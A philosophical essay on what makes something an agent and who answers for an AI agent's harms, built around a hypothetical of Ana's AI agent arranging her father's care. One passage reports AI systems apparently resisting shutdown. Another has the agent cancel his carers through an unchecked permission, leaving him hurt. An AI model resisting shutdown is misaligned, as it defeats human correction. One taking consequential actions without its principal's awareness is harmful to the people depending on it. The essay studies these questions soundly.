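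Asymmetry was the hardest to define. It can't just mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying somewhere. Statistical measures of influence don't settle it either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way after the first split second. Barandiaran and his co-authors therefore looked at who changes the *conditions* of the interaction:

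```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S),  where p is part of Q
```

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two lines are symmetrical because the agent and the environment each change under the other's influence. The third line breaks the symmetry because, for some interval T, the agent's own state changes p, the part of those conditions within its reach. The diver's muscles work for a moment to change the conditions from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often has to choose what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable.

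Their full definition combines the three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of its processes going. The norm comes from the network itself, because whatever would break it up is bad for it, whether or not anyone is there to judge.

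All living things meet this definition, but a system doesn't have to be alive to meet it. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that none of the three conditions mentions life, and that the processes in the network could be habits or patterns of brain activity instead of chemical reactions. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces the same idea from protocells, which are very simple cell-like systems, to human autonomy. But a system that only optimises a function someone else has fixed does not qualify, which excludes most of what computer scientists call agents.

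### Agents at a chosen level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, doubted that any single definition would suit every purpose. A buyer, a mechanic and an insurer notice different things about the same car, and each set of observable features is what they call a level of abstraction. Whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we describe it. At a given level, it must have:

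- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Their "autonomy" is weaker than operating unsupervised, and far weaker than governing oneself by values one accepts.

Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses, is the clearest example of why the level matters. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads that stand for moves. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes that move. After each game, the operator removes the beads Menace played if it lost, or adds more of them if it drew or won, so after enough games it stops losing.

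Someone who watches a single game sees no adaptability, so at that level Menace is not an agent. Over a whole tournament, the observer sees its way of playing change, so at that level it is an agent. An observer who can look inside the boxes sees that the rule stays the same and only the number of beads changes. Because that number is part of the machine's state, Menace is not an agent at this level.

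Ana's agent fits this pattern closely. Suppose she rejects a home because it is on a noisy road, and the agent stops suggesting homes on main roads. To Ana, the agent has adapted. The developer sees that the model's internal numbers stay the same throughout the task, while the record, which does the job of the beads, gets longer.

This seems to allow a firm to turn its program into an agent by hiding the code. Floridi and Sanders partly accept this, since they think a level that leaves out the code is right for users who have no access to it. But they hold that some levels serve a given purpose better than others. They also have a good reason not to insist on the most detailed level, since Ana too would no longer count as adaptable if we could describe her brain as fixed physical laws working on a changing state.

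#### Accountable but not responsible

Their proposal's bolder claim is that an agent counts as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. It is accountable for an outcome if it was the source. To be *responsible*, and so deserve praise or blame, it would also need the right intentions. Oedipus is accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he had tried to avoid it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child is the source of something good, although the dog treats the search as a game.

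If Ana's agent cancelled her father's current carer by mistake, it would be accountable in this sense. The fitting response would be to repair, disconnect or delete it, with no need to scold it. This view has some practical appeal because large teams build software out of parts that other people wrote, so the cancellation may not be any one person's fault.

But "accountable" usually means having to answer to someone, while Floridi and Sanders use it to mean little more than being an adaptive cause. A reader who misses the difference could easily conclude that the firm no longer has to answer for its product. A 2008 reply, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, looks at the same systems from the designer's level. It argues that a program whose governing table cannot be modified is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders's distinction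 helps locate the cause of harm, but it doesn't show that the people behind the system are any less responsible.

### Profiles and levels

Other accounts don't try to draw a single line. Chai and Railton give each system an "agential profile", which records how far it has each of seven capacities:

1. to represent its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do;
2. to have goals and spend resources on reaching them;
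3. to assign expected values to its options;
4. to select and start behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria;
5. to plan a sequence of actions and monitor itself in carrying it out;
6. to learn when results differ from what it expected;
7. to do all this more or less without outside control.

The capacities belong on one list because they work together. A system with no expectations, for example, has nothing to correct when things turn out differently. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these capacities. The larva of a sponge has only a precursor to a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and switch itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum are agents, provided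 we keep their limits in mind. A speck of dust might cross the room along the same path as the vacuum, but draughts alone can explain its movement.

*Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Dung relies on Dennett's intentional stance for the minimal form of goal-directedness. A chess program qualifies because we sometimes predict it better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state it keeps seeking out. Intentionality means acting for reasons, and Dung proposes that it is enough for an agent to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

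Autonomy and efficacy, as Dung defines them, depend heavily on how people have set a system up. He describes ChatGPT as starting only when someone gives it a prompt. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without another person's help, and a language model that only produces text needs others to act on it. Ana's agent has more efficacy if it can book a home outright than if someone must first press an "approve" button, although the model is the same. Awkwardly, this dimension also implies that someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, has diminished agency in this respect, however well they reason and plan.

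Jeff Sebo, as Facal reports, distinguishes three levels of agency. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which Sebo associates mostly with adult humans, adds the ability to assess oneself and to revise one's beliefs and desires in light of reasons. He ties moral status and responsibility more closely to intentional and rational agency than to minimal agency.

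A ladder like this suggests that each level depends on the one below. That seems right for animals but may not hold for machines. If Barandiaran is right about what minimal agency requires, an AI system might one day have something like beliefs and plans without the kind of agency a bacterium has.

### Five systems compared

The table applies each account to the same five systems. Some verdicts are the authors' own, such as Dung's on chess programs, and the others follow fairly directly from each account's definition.

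| System | Sets its own norm? | Agent at the user's level of description? | Seven capacities | Five dimensions | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, the owner sets the temperature | No, it reacts but doesn't adapt | Almost none | A trace of goal-directedness at most | Barely minimal, if that |
| Sponge larva | Yes | Only if experience changes how it responds | Low, with no planning | High on efficacy, minimal on goal-directedness and autonomy | Minimal |
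| Robot vacuum cleaner | No, the maker fixed its aim | Yes, if it visibly learns the room | Low, with some learning | High on efficacy when it cleans unaided, low on goal-directedness, some autonomy | Minimal |
| Chess program | No, the rules of chess define winning | Only if it learns between games | High within chess, if it learns | Goal-directed, may plan, little efficacy | Minimal, within the game |
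| Current AI agent | No, the user supplies the goal | Yes, within a task | High, but final goals mostly come from outside | High on planning; efficacy depends on who must approve | Minimal; intentional is in dispute |

Different tests rank the larva and the AI agent in opposite orders. The larva is an agent by the test of self-maintenance, but the software isn't. The software is far ahead on most of the listed capacities, since the larva couldn't plan a search, although the larva can act on the physical world without help. Floridi and Sanders's test may even count the vacuum as an agent and exclude the larva, because it requires adaptability, and an animal can keep itself alive with responses that never change with experience.

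The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and found moves that no one had taught it. Chai and Railton cite its developers' view that it improved as they took away human input. But it could not choose whether to try to win. AlphaZero therefore rates highly for independence if the measure is *how* a system pursues a goal, although its improvement is irrelevant to anyone who asks whose goal it is.

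### Whether anything is at stake for the machine

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models. A model fails the individuality condition because it is not the product of its own activity, and a finished conversation leaves no trace in the network. It fails normativity because it doesn't generate its own goals. It partly fails asymmetry because a prompt has to start and steer it. They compare the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and pursues his aims using notes and photographs.

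The harness does for a model roughly what the notes do for Leonard. It lets Ana's agent carry on for hours without a new prompt from her, so the objection about asymmetry loses much of its force. The other two objections remain. The argument behind them goes like this:

1. An agent must be able to succeed or fail by a norm of its own.
2. A norm is a system's own only if the system's continued organisation depends on meeting it.
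3. Nothing about an AI agent's continued organisation depends on whether it reaches its goals.
4. So an AI agent has no norms of its own, and it is not an agent.

Functionalists reject step 2 because they care about the role a goal plays in a system, and self-maintenance is only one of several sources of goals. Dominic Martin, an ethicist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, gave a definition of this kind at the Montreal symposium. According to Facal, Martin required only that an agent represent parts of the world, have motivational states such as goals or preferences, and be able to act based on both. A goal that Ana typed in could meet this standard if it guided the agent's choices and led it to correct its mistakes.

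Many human goals have nothing to do with staying alive, which seems to contradict step 2. A hunger striker, for example, acts against her own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues already allow for such cases by writing that behaviour may serve to maintain habits, coherence or psychological stability as well as a body. The hunger striker might therefore be preserving the person she takes herself to be. This answer is plausible, but it makes step 2 much harder to test. If a commitment or a habit can count as the thing that maintains itself, we need a way to tell which patterns in a machine's stored notes would not count.

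Bacteria also got their goals from outside, through natural selection, so Sebo's warning against stricter standards for machines applies to people who demand that goals have no external source. It doesn't apply to the self-maintenance argument, which is about what sustains a norm now. If chemists designed and built a working cell from scratch, a leak in its membrane would still threaten the cell itself. By contrast, Ana's agent has the goal of finding a care home only because she gave it that goal.

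A robot vacuum that drives back to its dock when its battery is low is a harder case. Its wheels need charge, and it gets charge only because its wheels take it to the dock, so moving and charging support each other. A defender of the argument can say that this loop keeps the vacuum moving but doesn't keep it in existence. After a year in a cupboard it is still the same vacuum, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding itself. That difference is real, but it looks more like one in how much of the system depends on its own activity than a sharp boundary.

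Some AI systems have also appeared to resist being shut down. Facal reports that participants in Montreal disagreed about whether this was a sign of emerging agency or only behaviour that resembles it. The self-maintenance account gives a reason to ask what purpose the resistance serves. If Ana's agent avoided being switched off only because it could not otherwise finish the booking, its survival would serve its task, whereas a bacterium's swimming towards food serves its survival. One could test this by giving the agent a task that is complete only once it has shut down. If it then shut down readily, its earlier resistance would have been a way of protecting the task.

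Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "failure". Something can fail by a standard that it uses to correct itself, and it can fail in a way that is bad *for it*. In a bacterium the two usually go together, but an AI agent can fail in the first way without failing in the second. If the agent books the wrong home and notices, it may cancel the booking and try again, so it does work to a standard. If it never notices, the mistake is bad for Ana's father but makes no difference to the agent. The self-maintenance argument gives a good reason to think that nothing is at stake for current AI agents. It doesn't show that acting requires a stake, because step 2 assumes that and the functionalist denies it.

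Floridi looked at similar systems and, as Barandiaran and Almendros report, called them "agency without intelligence", which is almost the reverse of Barandiaran's phrase. The two could agree about everything Ana's agent does and still disagree about whether it has agency, because Floridi counts acting without outside control as agency, while Barandiaran counts only activity by which a system keeps itself going.

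### Whether degrees are enough

Sebo proposes that we ask which capacities matter for the problem at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) object in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that this neglects the difference between having some agent-like qualities and having agency. They consider the difference categorical because it changes what we may expect of a system. In their view, we rely on a machine without trusting it, since we don't suppose that it understands what makes an act wrong or cares what happens to us.

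Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's own threshold requires neither life nor consciousness. Three factors must always influence an agent's actions and goals: what it has learned and achieved, the ways it can act, and its environment. Its actions and goals must change those factors in turn. A cat that has taken to pushing mugs off tables meets this standard. Language models did not when van Lier and Muñoz-Gil wrote, but the two thought that combining the memory system of the Smallville characters with tools for doing real work might be a way to meet it. They also say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves without being "authentic", since their reactions seem to depend on their kind rather than on individual experience. So a bacterium, which Barandiaran and his co-authors treat as a clear case of an agent, falls below this threshold.

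A threshold for agency is not obviously more precise than degrees of agency, because people who want a threshold can disagree widely about where it lies. The argument from how we treat agents isn't decisive either, because we can extend trust gradually. Parents trust a twelve-year-old with the shopping money before they trust her with the house. Even the three conditions in *Defining Agency* can come in degrees. Clémence Bergerot used essentially the same three and found rudimentary agency in systems trained by reinforcement learning.

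For many practical purposes, degrees of agency answer the question. If Ana wants to know how closely to watch her agent, it helps to know that it plans well, can pay deposits without asking and often misses its own mistakes. A verdict on whether it is truly an agent would add little. Degrees are less useful for deciding whether anything matters to the system. Dung says it doesn't always make sense to ask which of two systems has "more" agency, since each may be ahead in a different respect. A machine could improve on all seven of Chai and Railton's capacities and still have nothing at stake, because none of the seven covers that. A graded account can add having something at stake as another dimension, but someone still has to say what would count as having any of it.

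Minimal agency also doesn't settle whose decision the booking was, even where everyone grants it. The sponge larva is an agent on most of these accounts, but nobody could delegate a decision to it. Delegation requires an agent that can take instructions, as Ana's can. If she also wants one that can owe her an explanation and answer for a bad choice, she needs more than any account of minimal agency includes.

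## Agency spread over people and things, and who answers for it

So far we have asked separately whether Ana and the software are agents. Some sociologists and philosophers think it is a mistake to separate them, because they see an action as belonging to an arrangement of people and things. On this view, called distributed agency, Ana, the model, the harness, the home's website and the "approve" button made the booking together. The best-known version is actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed while studying how scientists and engineers work.

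### What things add to an action

In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) starts from the American debate over guns. Gun-control campaigners say that guns kill people, meaning that a gun can turn an angry citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, and that a gun only speeds up what its owner was going to do anyway.

Latour thinks both sides go wrong by treating the person and the thing as already fixed before they come together. In his account, someone who can't reach a goal, such as revenge, picks up a gun to help. They may then return to the original goal, or the gun's usual purpose may take over. More often, Latour thinks, a new goal appears that belonged to neither at the start, as when a man who wanted only to injure someone now wants to kill. Latour calls this shift translation, and says the actor is the man and the gun together. Because "agent"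 sounds odd for a gun, he uses "actant" for anything, human or not, that contributes to an action.

Something similar could easily have happened to Ana. She began by wanting a place where her father would be content, but the agent could compare only what homes publish, such as fees, distances, inspection ratings and vacancies. By the end of the evening she wanted the highest-ranked home with a free room, and she may not have noticed the change. Nobody at the software firm had that goal for her father.

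Latour's other famous example is the speed bump. A university wants drivers to slow down on campus. They may slow down at a sign out of concern for students, or at a bump to protect their suspension, but the result looks the same. Latour calls this delegation, in a wider sense than usual, because the engineers have handed the job of enforcing the limit to a concrete bump, which does it day and night without them. In Latour's similar example of seat belts, a driver may buckle up out of habit, or because the car is built not to start otherwise. A policeman would see the same lawful driving in both cases, and it is hard to say whether the morality is in the car or in the driver.

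In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects*, Madeleine Akrich (1992) uses the word "script" for the prediction about the world that a designer builds into an object. The prediction includes a user with particular tastes, skills and motives. The script of Ana's "approve" button is for one busy person who reads a summary and decides alone, and there is no second button for her father. A script is only an attempt to settle in advance how people will use something, so Ana can still ring him before she clicks, but nothing on the screen prompts her to.

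Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, is more interested in how artefacts shape the way people see and understand their situation. Kirchhoff's *Material Agency* illustrates this view with a blind man whose cane extends his awareness of the street beyond his own body. Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. It presents the foetus as a patient whose measurements may be abnormal, and so can confront the parents with a decision they would not otherwise have faced. A ranked list of homes, by contrast, can hide a decision from Ana. It only compares the homes with one another, so she may never ask whether her father would rather stay in his own house with more help.

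Pickering (2023) uses "agency" even more broadly, to mean simply doing something. This requires no goal, so it is weaker than minimal agency. His example is a series of experiments from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s that looked for free quarks, which would show up as an electric charge one-third of an electron's. Physicists floated tiny grains of graphite, and later small steel cylinders, in a magnetic field, and watched how they moved when two metal plates applied an electric field. In theory the plates should have been as close together as possible, but the samples kept surprising the physicists, who at one stage got credible results by moving the plates further apart. They tried something, saw what the apparatus did and changed it, a cycle Pickering calls a "dance of agency". On his account, agents are only the parts of the dance that have become stable for a while. Ana goes through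 a short version of this cycle when she rewords her request until the results make sense, and an update to the model could start it again.

### Rammert's levels

If everything that makes a difference is an actant, calling an AI agent an actant doesn't distinguish it from a hammer. The German sociologist Werner Rammert, like Latour, wants to study people and things together, but he thinks Latour flattens the differences between them. In *Where the action is* (2008), he sorts technical objects into five levels and uses the train brake to show how one kind of device can move up through all of them. The last column applies his scale to Ana's search.

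| Level | What defines it | A brake at this level | Ana's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Something outside moves it | A simple mechanical brake | A printed list of homes |
| Semi-active | It does one thing by itself | A brake with a small motor | A website that sorts homes by price when she clicks |
| Reactive | It has a feedback loop | A brake that adjusts to its own measurements | An alert that goes out when a room becomes free |
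| Proactive | Its programs start themselves | A high-speed train's brake that monitors conditions and starts braking | An agent that finds one home full and looks for another |
| Cooperative | Its parts coordinate with one another | Brakes on different wheels that exchange data | An agent that agrees a moving date with the home's booking software |

Ana's agent is therefore proactive, and becomes part of a cooperative system when it deals with other firms' software. Rammert thinks talk of agency adds nothing at the bottom two levels and little at the third, where the language of mechanics is enough. Such talk becomes useful once a device selects among several possible actions based on what it finds.

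Rammert's second scale, developed with Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, grades an act regardless of who or what performs it. At the lowest level, causality, the act makes a difference. At the next, contingency, the actor could have done something else. At the highest, intentionality, people use the language of aims and reasons to guide or interpret the act. Human beings do not always act at the highest level. A bank clerk may hand over five notes out of habit, while a cash machine checks the customer's identity and credit before it pays out.

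By this measure, Ana's click may rank below the agent's work. If she approves the booking as absently as she accepts cookies on a website, her click is little more than a cause, whereas the agent compared three homes and could have ranked them differently. Ana can move up the scale if something about the home bothers her and she stops to think about what she is doing, as people usually do when a routine breaks down. The agent easily reaches the top level, because Rammert requires only that people describe and steer it in terms of intentions. Hattiangadi could accept all of this and still deny that the agent has intentions.

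Rammert also asks who flies a planeload of tourists to Tenerife. The pilot commands the aircraft, but the autopilot does most of the flying, controllers on the ground direct the plane, and the airline chose the route and the date. He concludes that the people, machines and programs together fly the tourists there. This is a good explanation of how the flight came about, but after a crash the passengers' families would also want to know who was responsible.

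### Causing and acting

Many critics think the approach fails even before it is applied to crashes. *Accidental Agents* (Crowley, 2022) quotes two who say that it confuses acting with causing. Alf Hornborg accepts that objects constrain and prompt what people do, but distinguishes having purposes from "merely having consequences". Andreas Malm points out that a meteorite makes a difference to whatever it hits, but he counts something as an agent only if it both makes a difference and has a mind.

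Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, defends a view of agency based on effects and tries to avoid this objection by arguing that agency is more than causality. On this view, agency implies authorship, which means being both the cause and the occasion of an effect. Schreiber adds that an author in this sense need not be a person or have intentions. But then it is hard to see why the meteorite isn't the author of its crater. To exclude it, we would need a further condition, such as pursuing a goal or adjusting to what happens, and that condition, rather than authorship, would distinguish agents from mere causes. Rammert's scale fares better because the meteorite stays at the bottom.

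A related complaint is that actor-network theory makes a person no different from a door. Latour denies this in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, the book chapter that contains the gun and the speed bump. He says he is not throwing everything "into the same pot", only refusing to begin by dividing the world into subjects and objects. He argues that purposeful action belongs to institutions, not to objects or humans, and that a gunner without an army is a human being but not a soldier. He is right that many intentions need institutions. Ana could not intend to book a care place in a world without contracts or care homes. But it doesn't follow that the intention belongs to the institutions, because they only made it possible for Ana to have it.

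Kirchhoff distinguishes a strong and a weak version of material agency. In the strong version, which he finds in Latour, a thing that plays the role we would normally assign to a person makes a contribution that is no different in principle from the person's. In the weak version, the person and the thing form a coupled system, and we can't properly explain what happens without the thing, but the human body still makes a special contribution. For example, a blind man and his cane find the way together, but only the man is trying to get somewhere. Kirchhoff defends the weak version, arguing that agency depends on relations between people and things but that those relations are not symmetrical.

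The weak version seems right, but it concedes most of what the critics argue. Hornborg already agrees that objects shape what people do, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether to call this agency. The weak version also fits canes better than AI agents. A cane does nothing unless someone is holding it, whereas Ana's agent can rank homes and send messages while she sleeps. Her body contributes nothing then, so any remaining asymmetry between her and the software must come from something else, such as the fact that the decision concerns her father.

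### What politics needs

The political objection is that people who want to change something need to know who is doing it and who could stop. Jane Bennett, a political theorist, spreads agency over "assemblages" of people and matter. Crowley quotes Thomas Lemke's verdict that in attacking a humanist account of politics, she also "gets rid of politics". Malm thinks resisting climate change will take the most distinctively human kind of action, and that a theory that plays this down will hinder that resistance.

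Crowley replies that the critics have misread their main targets. Bennett writes that she can't envision a society so egalitarian that it wouldn't put human health and survival first, and William Connolly, another target, reserves "complex agency" for humans and calls for general strikes. Both want people to act with a better understanding of what they depend on. Crowley concedes that Latour has trouble making room for open conflict, and proposes that political agency can be both distributed and decisive. Suppose some families force a software firm to change how its agent treats elderly people. They would need activity logs, a messaging group and a complaints procedure, and Crowley would credit the campaign to the whole alliance of people and things, without ranking its members in advance.

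This may explain how the families became powerful enough to win, but not where they should send their demands. They need to address someone who can understand a demand and act on it.

Sharon Krause's *Agency* (Political Concepts, 2017) accepts that agency is distributed, and rejects the idea that it consists of choosing and controlling what one does. Krause argues that what we manage to do depends on how other people interpret and respond to our actions. A lecturer who walks to the front of the room begins the course only if the students treat her as beginning it. As a student, Krause raised funds door to door with a young black man she calls David. One evening, in a rich white suburb, he was late for his lift, and the manager told him he could at least have run. David answered that if he ran there, people would think he had stolen a television. The neighbours' assumptions would have made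 his running a different act from hers. Likewise, Ana's father may say that he doesn't want to move, but it will have no effect if Ana and her software both ignore him.

Krause still distinguishes agents from causes. Hurricane Katrina brought misery to New Orleans, but nobody holds the hurricane accountable. Agents can respond to norms, or ideas about what ought to be. Some animals may do so to a degree, but soil and sound waves do not. People who have this capacity can be accountable even for harm they neither intended nor controlled, such as the effects of an unconscious bias. We can ask them to acknowledge the harm and act differently from now on, but Krause doesn't mean that we should blame them as if they had done it on purpose.

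AI agents pose a problem for this test, which Krause wants to pick out those we can hold to account. If Ana tells her agent that it is unfair to her father to consider only homes near her brother, it will probably widen the search, which looks like responding to a norm. But the agent hasn't taken on any commitment by changing its list. In people, the ability to respond to a norm and the ability to answer for breaking it nearly always go together. Software may have only the first, so we can't treat its response to a norm as a sign that it can answer for breaking one.

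### When an AI agent does harm

Responsibility is the hardest problem for the view that agency is distributed. Suppose the home's website offers Ana's father a room from 1 June, but the home then writes that the room won't be ready until the 8th. The agent files the message but leaves the old date in its record. It then cancels his carers' daily morning visits from the 1st. The software firm lets it cancel services without approval because users had complained about too many approval requests. The cancellation is on the ninth line of a weekly summary, which Ana skims. The care company's system accepts it automatically. On the third morning without a visit, her father falls and lies on the kitchen floor until the evening.

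Latour's account explains the accident well. He describes an overhead projector that people treat as a single thing, or don't notice at all, until it breaks down and the repairers find many parts inside. People saw Ana's agent as just "the agent" while it worked, but now they see a model, a harness, an out-of-date record and a setting that somebody chose. A different setting, a closer reading of the summary or a phone call from the care company would have prevented the fall.

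But Latour moves too quickly from what caused a harm to who must answer for it when he adds that responsibility "must be shared among the various actants". The date on the website was one of the causes, but it can't owe anyone an apology. Floridi and Sanders would call the software accountable, but by this they mean only that it was a source of the harm.

*Behind the Paper*, an essay on a 2026 article about AI agents, shares the view that action is spread over people, AI systems and institutions, but uses it to look for the people who should answer. It proposes examining who or what takes the initiative, how far its decisions extend, who supervises it, and who bears responsibility. In this case, the software started the cancellation, its permissions extended to care that a vulnerable man relied on, the only supervision was one line in a summary, and nobody had settled in advance who would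 answer for mistakes. The essay observes that accountability can erode even while people remain in the process, because their roles become blurred.

#### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with some machines there may be nobody to hold responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
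2. A machine that learns follows rules that its makers did not write, and neither they nor its users can predict everything it will do.
3. So for some of what such a machine does, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Society must then either give up these machines or accept what Matthias called a responsibility gap.

In Ana's case, the second step is true of the particular act, because nobody at the firm could have predicted that this message would go into a folder without changing that date. But the firm could easily have predicted that an agent with permission to cancel services would sometimes cancel the wrong one, and that for some users the service would be care. It also fully controlled that permission. The firm is therefore no more excused than the owner of a dangerous dog who couldn't have known which child it would bite.

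Matthias could fairly reply that foreseeing that something will go wrong is very little to base responsibility on. It is enough for a product with one function, such as a lift, but an agent that can do almost anything a person can do on a computer can also do harm in ways that nobody would think to list. The responsibility gap probably does widen as agents become more general, though a sensible firm would have considered the risk of an agent cancelling an old man's care.

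Even then, a different gap may remain, between the harm and anyone's guilt. An engineer who removed a confirmation step to please users was careless at worst, which can seem too small a fault to match the harm to a man who spent a day on the floor. The same is true of many ordinary accidents, and Krause's idea of accountability is most useful in such cases. The firm can acknowledge what happened, compensate him and restore the confirmation step, whether or not anyone there deserves much blame.

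#### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worries more that blame will fall on the wrong person than that it will fall on nobody. She describes a *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

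In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never correctly predicted her path, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. That is consistent with Elish's argument, which requires only that the person in the crumple zone gets a larger share of the blame than they had of the control.

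Ana is in much the same position. The firm can truthfully say that it notified her and that she had a week to reverse the cancellation, and she did skim the summary. But the firm chose to make a message about her father's care look like the other lines in the summary, and she can't be expected to have read every line as if his safety depended on it. If the care company employs someone to review its automatic cancellations, that person could be blamed too. An "approve" button would not necessarily have helped, because a click among dozens of others can give a person more of the blame without giving them more control.

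#### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried in 2018 to say what kind of control would make it fair to hold people responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from a debate about weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapon systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. They turned this into two conditions for a system and the people around it:

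- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing.** Its behaviour can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and understands their own responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system from moment to moment. A well-designed agent could meet both while Ana was asleep. If the agent were badly designed, her clicking "approve" all day would not guarantee that it met either one.

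Ana's agent failed the tracking condition. She had an overriding reason not to leave her father without care, and the new date was in her inbox, but neither affected what the agent did. It would have acted differently if its designers had made it check, before stopping any care, that a replacement had begun. It is harder to say whose reasons a system should track, because the agent did track the firm's aim of reducing interruptions.

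It is less clear whether the case meets the tracing condition. Ana knew about her father but not that the agent could cancel his carers without asking. The engineers knew what the agent could do but had never heard of her father. Perhaps a product manager knew both that cancellations needed no approval and that people were using the agent to arrange care. If so, that person can answer for what happened. If not, the condition fails, but we shouldn't conclude that nobody is responsible, because firms could then protect themselves by making sure that no employee understood the whole product. It makes more sense to treat tracing as a duty. A firm that releases an agent should make sure that someone knows both what it can do without approval and what people use it for, and the firm is at fault if nobody does.

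Liu and Xu suggest matching control to risk. An AI system could handle routine tasks alone, work under supervision on tasks of moderate risk, and only assist with dangerous ones, where people would make the decisions. This is sensible, but it depends on whoever sorts the tasks by risk. The firm in Ana's case had classed "cancel a service" as routine, which is right for a magazine subscription but was wrong for her service.

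#### What the word "agentic" can hide

How people describe the accident therefore matters. At a philosophy conference, Hipólito (2026) argued that the label "agentic AI" gives institutions a kind of immunity, because it presents a statistical model as the actor and obscures the human decision-makers. Hipólito holds that responsibility stays with the people who design, prompt and deploy these systems, and with those who have the power to act, correct and justify.

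"The agent cancelled your father's visits" and "We allowed our product to cancel care without asking you" could both be accurate, but only the second mentions a decision that someone could have made differently. Isam Faik's warning about spreading responsibility too thinly applies to the first. Hipólito's argument is about the effect of calling software an agent, so it holds even if the software turns out to be one by some standards philosophers have proposed.

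The label is only partly to blame, however. An agent in the older sense has a principal, who usually can't escape a contract by saying that her solicitor signed it. But the firm sold the software as *Ana's* agent, which makes her the principal. The word can therefore shift responsibility from the firm to either the machine or the customer. Hipólito's list has a similar weakness, because it includes those who prompt the system, as Ana did. The other part of Hipólito's criterion, the power to correct, keeps her from taking most of the blame, because the firm can restore the confirmation step for every user tomorrow, while she can only read her own summaries more carefully.

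Ana's father will probably still ask her, not the firm, why nobody came. She owes him an answer because she arranged his care and he trusts her, even though she neither intended nor knew about the cancellation. She can tell him what happened, say she is sorry and ring the carers herself. By doing so she would be accountable in Krause's sense, without reducing what the firm owes them both.

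## What human agency consists of

By Davidson's standard, a man who lights a cigarette while wishing he had never taken up smoking is acting intentionally and for a reason, but he might well complain that the habit is running his life. People who worry about what AI agents will do to human agency fear a similar loss of control over their lives, though they don't usually expect everyone to stop acting intentionally.

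### Governing oneself

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, tries to explain the smoker's trouble by the structure of his will. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. His example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

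Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. An unwilling addict fights it but always gives in. A "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The willing addict's will isn't free, since he would take the drug whether or not he wanted the craving to move him. But Frankfurt thinks he takes it freely and may be responsible for doing so, because he has made the desire his own.

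A wanton can be clever and patient about getting what he wants, but he never asks whether to want it. If Ana's AI agent has desires at all, this describes it fairly well, since it pursues whatever goal it is given. On the evening of the booking, Ana wants to be finished, but she also wants not to be someone who settles her father's future because she is tired. If tiredness makes her click, she does what she wants, but she acts on a desire she didn't want to be moved by.

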